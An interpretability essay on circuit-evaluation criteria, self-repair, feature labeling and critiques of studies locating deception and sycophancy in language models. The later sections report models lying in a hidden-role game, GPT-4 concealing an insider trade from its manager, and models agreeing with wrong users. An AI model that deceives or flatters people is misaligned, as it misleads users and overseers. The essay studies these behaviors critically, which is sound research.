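Whether the backup name movers belong in the circuit depends on the criterion. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit came. Someone who cared only about faithfulness would leave the backups out.

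Their completeness criterion gives the opposite answer, that the circuit must include the backup name movers. It requires the circuit to respond to any further ablation as the full model does. If one ablates the three name movers in both, the full model's behavior hardly changes, while a circuit without the backups has nothing left to copy the name.

A third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude heads that do nothing. A head passes if removing it changes the circuit's logit difference after some other set of heads, chosen by the researcher, has been removed. To test head 9.0, one of the backups, the researchers first removed the name movers and the negative name movers. Removing 9.0 then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the original 3.56. A change in either direction counts. With the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's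 logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts in favor of keeping 9.6.

The 26-head circuit isn't complete either. A search for damaging combinations of heads found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

With a cutoff like this, small differences in procedure can change the list. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also lists eight backup name movers and credits them to the same research, but it includes head 11.3 instead of the 2022 version's 9.0.

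### Two components that can each do the job alone

A constructed example shows how the criteria can disagree. Two networks each have two components, A and B, and need a score of 3 to give the right answer. In the standby network, A writes 3 and B writes whatever is still missing, which is normally nothing. In the twin network, A and B both always write 3, and a later step caps the total at 3.

| | Standby network | Twin network |
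|---|---|---|
| A and B write, with nothing removed | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Final score, with nothing removed | 3 | 3 |
| Final score without A | 3 | 3 |
| Final score without B | 3 | 3 |
| Final score without both | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Removing both shows that the pair is necessary. Keeping only one at a time shows that A and B are each a perfectly faithful circuit. Since there are only two components, removing B is the same experiment as keeping only A, but the researcher treats the result as evidence that B is unnecessary in the first case and that A is sufficient in the second.

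*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this. When several connections can each produce a result alone, the smallest faithful circuit includes only one of them, which can be any of them, while the smallest complete circuit includes them all.

None of the removal tests can distinguish the standby network, where B is a backup, from the twin network, where B does as much as A. To tell them apart, one has to record what B writes when nothing has been removed. Calling B a "backup" is a claim about the intact network as well as the damaged one, so ablation results alone don't establish it.

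### Self-repair

Self-repair is the general term for later components making up for the loss of an earlier one, as in the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score when one ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect on the score. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct score. Ablating it removes the 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who judged this head by ablation would credit it with 0.2, less than half of what it normally contributes.

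Researchers have found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, even when only a single head was ablated. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the prediction was better than before the ablation.

Some self-repair occurs because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda think this explains possibly 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the remaining contributions grew on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

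Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models were trained without it and also compensate.

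Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even their reduced effects stand out. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, but it is weaker for IOI, where removing all the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%. They also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on general text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes these heads only on IOI sentences.

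Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how hard the backups are to find. In their version of the experiment, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution had partly compensated for the ablation.

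They then ranked the other heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the name movers were removed scored 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the result is specific to the name movers. But the backups' initial 0.57 is more than a fifth of the intact model's logit difference, so "dormant", the word Gong and colleagues use for such heads, seems too strong.

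Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on at all. They varied an upstream signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) to the value it has on a prompt with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of each downstream unit r. For most units it followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A unit with a negative γ, called a counterweight, contributes more as the upstream signal weakens, starting with the first drop. If the unit responded only to a failure, its contribution would stay flat until the failure and then jump. Most of the work used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where 68 of 81 units had a reliable slope. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

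In this account, an ablation sets λ to a value the researcher doesn't choose. Zero, mean and resample ablation give different values, which also vary from prompt to prompt, so the three methods may well produce different amounts of repair.

This seems compatible with the rise from 0.57 to 1.68, because a unit with a negative slope can still make a positive contribution in the intact model. It is less clear whether one rule covers all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues tested few tasks and the line bends once the signal goes past full reversal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes the repair in GPT-2 XL to heads that stop suppressing the answer, other components that contribute more, and rescaling. With ten heads ablated, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. The paper also found self-repair without deletion in Pythia-410M, where some heads had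 their weights compressed to 4 bits but kept running.

### The 87% under other methods

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the faithfulness of the IOI circuit with seemingly minor changes to the procedure.

- The circuit specifies connections between heads, but the original test ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections gave substantially higher scores.
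- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for individual connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- The original test left each head in the circuit intact only at certain words in the sentence. Leaving it intact at every word or ablating the other heads everywhere are different tests, and ignoring the distinction between positions lowered the scores.
- Scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages for mean ablation. They were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

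Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit prefers the right name by more than the full model does, or below 0%, meaning it prefers the wrong one. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with individual connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides a lot of variation between sentences. The middle half of the per-sentence percentages can span about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent.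 Such outliers are expected when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero.

Miller and colleagues argue that the true value depends on the ablation chosen, so these differences are not noise around a single value. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with the same information from another input, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this program, but they searched with resample ablation and used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, so the algorithms seemed to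 make mistakes. With matching ablations, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Likewise, mean ablation in the IOI experiments preserves the information that a name should come next. What people call the IOI circuit therefore only chooses between two names, given that the model predicts a name. With zero ablation, the circuit would also need the part that makes the model predict a name. This explains why different ablations can give different circuits, but it doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. A score that depends on how many sentences go into an average is less reliable, because that number is hardly part of the task. A high score also wouldn't show that the circuit is the only one, as other researchers have found different IOI circuits that are about as faithful.

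### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pass the weight-based copying test with the sign reversed. They attend to a name and lower its score, which works against the right answer on IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which avoids high loss in training when the predictions are wrong.

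McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They found that when earlier components of the model predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score, whether or not the token is a name. They call this copy suppression. For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

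On IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses it, as it would any copied word. This makes the prediction worse because "Mary" happens to be correct. On general text, however, the head lowers the model's loss. The researchers examined cases from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and about 80% of those cases were copy suppression.

The new label also describes the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends most strongly to that same token.

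To measure how much of the head this explains, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended token. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

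share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

Here D is the average divergence from the original predictions, and "head ablated" means mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head mattered most.

Unlike "negative name mover", this label specifies a mechanism, so a head that lowered the right name's score for some other reason would fit the old label but not the new one. About 23% of the direct effect remains unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. The hedging hypothesis also remains possible, since removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, as one would expect if the head helped the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues say this could be incidental and leave open why such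 heads form.

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair on IOI. Without the name movers, earlier components predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair after researchers ablated the name movers in layer 9. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop.

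Suppression can also help with IOI, depending on which name it affects. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) mean-ablated heads one at a time in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters to find the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name. In all three models, that head attended to the repeated name and lowered its score. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a small model that performs the task with two heads, one that supports both names and one that mostly raises the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. If GPT-2 small had worked like this, a head that lowers a name's score might have been labeled for helping with the task.

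## Features named by what activates them and by what they cause

McDougall and colleagues studied one attention head in detail before they renamed it. A sparse autoencoder may have millions of features, too many to study this way, so researchers usually have another language model label them. These labels describe the texts that activate each feature. Someone who wants to stop a model from lying needs to know how a feature affects the output, and its label may be a poor guide to that.

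### How a feature gets an automatic label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a typical pipeline.

1. Collect. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Describe. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. It writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
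3. Score. A model receives only the description and has to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts. In detection, it picks out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and it judges whether the marks are on the right ones. An older method, simulation, has the model estimate the activation at every token and correlates the estimates with the real values.

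For example, one feature activated on phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label covers prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often ones that indicate a return or reversal.

The label depends on which excerpts the second model reads. When it read only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the labels were concise but often didn't cover weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activations sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

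Every step here tests what the feature responds to, so even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore class automatic labels as evidence of association, which doesn't establish a causal role.

### High scores for inaccurate labels

The labels may not even predict activity well. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that fit its label, and only half of the sentences that activated it fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in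 a sentence about Philadelphia.

Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly expected, because all 300 scores were already high. But Huang and colleagues also show how a bad label can get a perfect score. The simulation score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001", so the label is wrong about half of what it covers. The score can expose the error only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

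Huang and colleagues also tested what the neurons cause. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then patching in their activations from the same sentence with "2000" should make the model answer "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as random neurons. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the concept did far better. In this case, the neurons' activity did contain information about what they cause, but much of it seems to have been lost when GPT-4 put it into words. A strong effect still required patching hundreds of neurons, and they found no task where patching a single neuron changed the answer.

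Labels for sparse-autoencoder features score higher than labels for neurons, but the scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) relabelled and rescored the same features under different conditions. For three of four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features on two random draws of excerpts overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The average score barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this instability.

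*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. A rule that used only the structure of the test items and ignored the labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence for a label, though this doesn't prove that published rankings of features are wrong.

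### Labels based on effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the usual labels, based on what activates a feature, with labels based on output. They used two output-based methods. VocabProj estimates the feature's direct effect by passing its direction through the unembedding, and lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. TokenChange is an intervention test that fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A model then turns each list of tokens into a description.

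One of their features is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promotes talk of war in the output. Naming it only by what activates it or only by what it causes would be misleading, since the two together suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested the labels on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first five, which is a fairly lenient standard. The output test used steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model writes. They steered with the labelled feature and two random ones, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label.

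Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, and labels based on output generally did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests. In a manual comparison of output-based VocabProj labels with activation-based labels for 100 features, the two were similar in 41% of cases. The output label was more general in 23%, the labels described complementary aspects of the feature in another 23%, and they had no clear relation in 13%. All of these labels had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

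Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in a large collection of text activates it, but other text may still activate it. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features are dead by this definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on what dead features promote in the output. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9% of those tested in MLP layers.

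In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked which features are worth steering. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose logits its direction raises most. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score is how much strong steering with the feature raises the listed tokens' probability, weighted by rank, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

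They computed input and output scores for 100 features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the early layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it, the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

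Dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the listed tokens appeared in steered text. That increase is partly built into the design, because the output score already measures how much steering promotes those tokens. A better check is AxBench, a benchmark in which a separate model grades steered text for the concept, fluency and instruction-following. Filtering raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, while simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The "2–3x" improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered results with lower scores published by the benchmark's creators.

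### Why activity does not determine effect

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature can be explained by the texts that activate it and how well it can be explained by its effects. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that evidence about what activates a feature generally isn't enough to determine its effects.

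Let F(x) be the model's output when its activations are x. Pick a direction ζ at right angles to every difference between activations that the researcher has observed, and define a second network

G(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero on everything observed, so F and G produce exactly the same data. Now intervene by adding u to the activations. The output of G changes by ζ·u more than the output of F. If u points even partly outside the observed differences, ζ can be chosen to make this extra amount anything at all, positive or negative. The data therefore leave both the size and the sign of the intervention's effect open.

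How much this matters depends on how varied the observed activations are. Guo and colleagues grouped their evaluation prompts into sets of at most eleven, so nearly every steering edit was bound to go outside the activations they had observed. Still, the methods differed greatly in practice when used to predict whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the score of the right answer. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases where ablation had any effect. Linear probes gave it in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

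One example, chosen after the results were known, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

Labels based on effects have a similar weakness, because a feature's effect may depend on the text. A feature may do something different after "In my experience," than in the middle of a game. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features in many contexts where they were active and found that few changed the output in a consistent direction.

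### Lies in a game of hidden roles

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception labels on models that were lying. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players have secret loyalties. They prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win, made it the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president, and gave it a made-up record of the earlier rounds. In round six, the other players have nominated the model, and two demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying in speeches but also state that nobody can check and that the new president can pardon it. DeLeeuw and colleagues counted a speech as deceptive if the model misstated its party.

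All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs in place of the parties, six out of six did. Some answers were honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing a version called "Truthers vs Liars", announced that it was a Liar, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials.

The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, which is too few to compare models. A model that lies half the time will lie in both of two trials a quarter of the time. A model that lies one time in five has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials, so the models behind the "38 out of 38" result could lie at very different rates. Because the models were told to win ruthlessly, the results are also weak evidence of whether they would lie unprompted, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge.

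The researchers then looked at automatically labelled features in Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. That may have little to do with the lie, since the game is about secret roles and an honest player would probably activate it too. They got similar results on transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 made an insider trade and hid it from its manager. But Gemma was only processing another model's lie in those transcripts, so its features could at most have shown that it recognized the lie.

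The intervention test used Llama 3.3 70B and the snail version of the game. Through a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire, the team adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, dishonesty, identity and concealment, on a scale from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1. The model, whose role was leader of the slugs, kept claiming "I am a Snail". It lied whether the team set the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1, but they could stop it from mentioning bananas by adjusting a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts".

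Their main text reports that no deception feature, turned all the way down, stopped the lying. An appendix lists three exceptions to the general failure of steering:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximizing a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
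- Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

Oddly, the feature that stopped lies without such damage was labelled as about grammar, and the one that caused lies was labelled as about the victims. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many times they tested each feature, so these results could be flukes.

The banana comparison shows that the dashboard could change the model's output, but it compares mentioning a topic with choosing to lie. Suppressing certain words is enough to stop the model from mentioning bananas, whereas the model can falsely claim to be a snail without using any words about deception. A closer comparison would have checked whether turning down the deception features stopped the model from talking about deception. If it did, these features would work just like the banana feature, and their labels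 would accurately describe a topic.

### Why the deception features failed

The labels may be wrong. The results of Huang and colleagues make this easy to believe of any one label, but it would be a coincidence if four separate labels were all wrong about deception.

It seems more likely that the labels accurately describe the texts they were based on, but that a lie told in a game differs from those texts. A news story about a dishonest politician contains words like "misleading" and "false", while the lie "I am a Liberal" contains no such words and is exactly what an honest Liberal would say. An overview of earlier work by Huan and colleagues raises the same worry about probes, which may learn to recognize text about deception instead of deception itself. If this explanation is right, the mistake is to take the label "deception" to mean that the model is deceiving someone.

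This explanation doesn't fit very well with the rules of Secret Agenda, which discuss lying and deception at some length. A feature for text about deception should have been active on the prompt, even if it wasn't active on the speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activity on the prompt and the speech separately. Running the same features on ordinary articles about fraud would help show whether their topic labels are accurate, because accurately labeled features should be active there.

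Third, many features may contribute to lying, so that changing one at a time has little effect. In the twin network from the previous section, removing either component alone likewise changes nothing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that supplementing the top-scoring features with related ones, into which a concept may have split, can improve steering.

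The three-feature exception is hard to count as support because the resulting text was incoherent. The intervention may have damaged the model's ability to play at all. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest instead that features for strategic deception may be so closely tied to playing the game that one can't be removed without the other. Applying the same suppression to a player with no reason to lie would help distinguish these explanations, as would steering larger groups of features. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered random groups of deception and roleplay features together in the same Llama model, though for a different purpose.

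The two main findings may also be less independent than they look. If a feature is already inactive while the model lies, suppressing it should change nothing, which would explain why steering failed. This is only a guess, because the researchers observed the inactivity in Gemma and the failed steering in Llama. It also depends on how the dashboard steered the model. The study of subjective experience describes steering through Goodfire as adding a scaled version of the feature, and adding a negative multiple would have an effect even if the feature were inactive.

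A failed steering test can also mean that the steering was too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), between 2.7% and 46% of features, depending on the layer, did not respond within the range tested. In *Secret Agenda*, steering some features at full strength broke the model's output, so the steering can't have been too weak for those features, but it might have been for others.

Within its small samples, the study shows that one can't rely on a feature labelled "deception" to be active during a lie or to prevent one. It doesn't settle whether Llama or Gemma has a mechanism for lying.

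### What separates the insider traders

DeLeeuw and colleagues were more optimistic about using features without their labels. They built 149 prompts from the insider-trading experiment and sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into three groups: "engagement" if the model executed the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but didn't execute it, and "refusal" for everything else. For each feature, they then computed

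|average activation in engagement − average activation in refusal|

and ranked the features by this difference. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters, for autoencoders trained on an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that such patterns can distinguish deceptive from compliant responses.

But "engagement" here means making the trade. In the original experiment, the deception came afterwards, when GPT-4 hid the reason for the trade from its manager. A model that made the trade and admitted it would count as engaging, and a model that lied without trading would count as refusing.

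The top features, which include "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", suggest a simpler explanation. A response that places an order contains a quantity and a command to buy, and most other responses don't. The "refusal" group includes every other response, so it may also contain confused or off-topic answers that never declined anything. DeLeeuw and colleagues take the features as a sign of "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns", but the separation shows only that the model placed an order in one group and not in the other, which one could learn by reading the output.

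Finding features for deception would require comparing trades that the model reports honestly with trades that it conceals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this kind of design for Among Us, another game of hidden roles. Its data include 1,616 statements in which a player with a deceptive role says nothing false, and 1,616 in which a player with an honest role says something false. Honest players rarely lie, so the researchers produced all of the second kind by instructing the model to assert a specific falsehood, and these lies may differ from those a player tells to win. Secret Agenda would allow a closer comparison, because a Liberal and the Fascist Leader can both say "I am a Liberal."

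## Attention heads labelled as responsible for lying

Adjusting "deception" features did little to stop the lies in the game of hidden roles, but researchers have changed how often models say false things by altering a small number of attention heads. They chose the heads by different rules and have applied the label "lying" to heads with opposite effects. Huan and colleagues found that a model told fewer lies after they removed the heads they had chosen, while Pandey removed a different set from another model and found that it agreed with more false statements.

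### Heads whose removal stops a lie

Huan and colleagues define lying by comparing two error rates. Let P(truth) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Then

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), when the prompt only asks the question

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth), when the prompt also tells the model to answer falsely

They searched for heads using questions where the first rate was below 0.1 and the second was above 0.9, so the model almost always knew the answer and almost always lied when told to.

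Trying every set of 12 heads out of 1,024 would take far too long, so the search picked heads one at a time. It zeroed the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept that head at zero while testing for the best second head, and so on. This method can miss heads that compensate for each other, but zeroing the 12 heads it found still brought P(lying) down to roughly P(hallucination).

Damage to the model alone can't easily explain this result, because gibberish and refusals would also count as lies by this measure. The score falls only if the model gives the correct answer. In one longer example, the prompt asked the model to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is. The intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed out, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

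It is less clear that these heads are specific to lying. Other experiments in the same paper trace part of how a chat model produces a lie. A few fixed markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. When the model lies, the marker positions attend to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last position then reads the result around layer 13. Blocking the attention to words like "lie" disrupted the lying, so at least part of this process carries the instruction to lie.

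Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these positions as a scratchpad specifically for lying, because zeroing the same modules did little when the model answered truthfully. But a plain question contains no instruction to avoid the obvious answer. A closer comparison would be an honest request with the same output, such as "Name an Australian city that is not the capital." If the model without the 12 heads said "Canberra" here too, the heads' role would be more general than lying. Their check on general ability, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, doesn't settle this either, because they ran it on a steered model, not one with heads removed.

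In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) give some reason to suspect that the heads have a more general function. Using the same Llama model, they patched each head's average activation from lying runs into honest runs. Only a handful of heads, all in the middle layers, had a large effect.

They also tracked how the model separates true statements from false ones, by taking the difference in each layer between the average activation on true statements and the average on false ones. At first, the direction of this difference is about the same whether the model is prompted to be honest or to lie. In the lying runs, it then turns from layer to layer until it points almost the opposite way. The same turn occurs when the model is prompted to be sycophantic, and when it has to say whether an object is to the left or right from another person's point of view, a task that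 involves no falsehood.

Patching the strongest heads into an honest run produced both the turn and a shift towards false answers, while patching random heads did almost nothing. Yang and colleagues infer that the turn and the behavior have a common cause, not that one causes the other. They report this patching only for lying prompts, so we don't know whether the same heads also change "left" to "right". If they do, "answer-reversing head" would be a better label than "lying head".

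### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey asked a different question: when a model agrees with a user who is wrong, does it fail to notice the mistake, or does it notice and agree anyway? To find heads that register a mistake, Pandey measured how differently each head writes to the residual stream in two conditions:

w = ‖ W_O (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻) ‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the averages of what the head has gathered from the text in each condition, the matrix W_O converts this into what the head adds to the stream, and ‖…‖ is the length of the resulting vector. Pandey calls w the write-norm. If a head writes (3, 4) on average in one condition and (0, 0) in the other, its write-norm is 5. It would also be 5 if the head wrote (−3, −4) instead of (3, 4). The write-norm measures how much a head's average output changes between conditions, but not the direction of the change, and it can be high even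 if no later component uses the head's output.

The sycophancy contrast compares prompts in which a user states a wrong belief with prompts in which the user states a right one. In both, the user says "I believe the answer to" a trivia question is a particular answer, then asks "Am I correct?" The contrast that Pandey calls lying compares false statements with true ones, but the model only has to judge the statements, so it doesn't lie in either condition.

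For a model with N heads, Pandey kept the top √N heads (rounded up) from each ranking. Two random lists of this length would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, the two lists of 15 heads had 13 in common. Across twelve models from five companies, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

A head belongs to the shared circuit if it meets four criteria:

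1. It is near the top of both lists, with different questions in each task.
2. It writes in a similar direction in both tasks.
3. Patching supports a causal role. Pandey patched heads one by one in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and used coarser methods in larger ones.
4. It matters for the model's behavior. Pandey assesses this one separately, because it fails in the largest models.

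Pandey seems to have selected heads using only the first criterion. Pandey ablated 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 25 in Qwen3-8B and 57 in Llama-3.1-70B, exactly the numbers that passed that criterion. Applying the second criterion to each head would probably have excluded some, since in five of the six models with published figures, at least one of the top 20 heads wrote in opposing directions on the two tasks.

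The large overlap is also less surprising because both contrasts compare something true with something false. When Pandey replaced the second task with one that involved no judgment of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. The comparison with actual lies is more informative. Pandey told seven models to assert a falsehood and ranked their heads again. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying (6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B). This overlap is still well above chance. In path patching experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, individual connections also had very similar effects in all three tasks, with correlations above 0.97. But such partial overlap is hard to reconcile with Pandey's statement that the same set of heads emerges in all three.

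Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero increased the share of wrong users the model agreed with from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with matching weight norms had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference, not knowledge.

In Qwen3-8B, however, zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy from 100% to 39%. Pandey suggests that the direction of the effect depends on a model's balance between agreeing and disagreeing before the heads are zeroed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50%, which Pandey counts as another case of preserved knowledge. But if half the statements were true, guessing would also give 50%, so the model may have had no knowledge to preserve.

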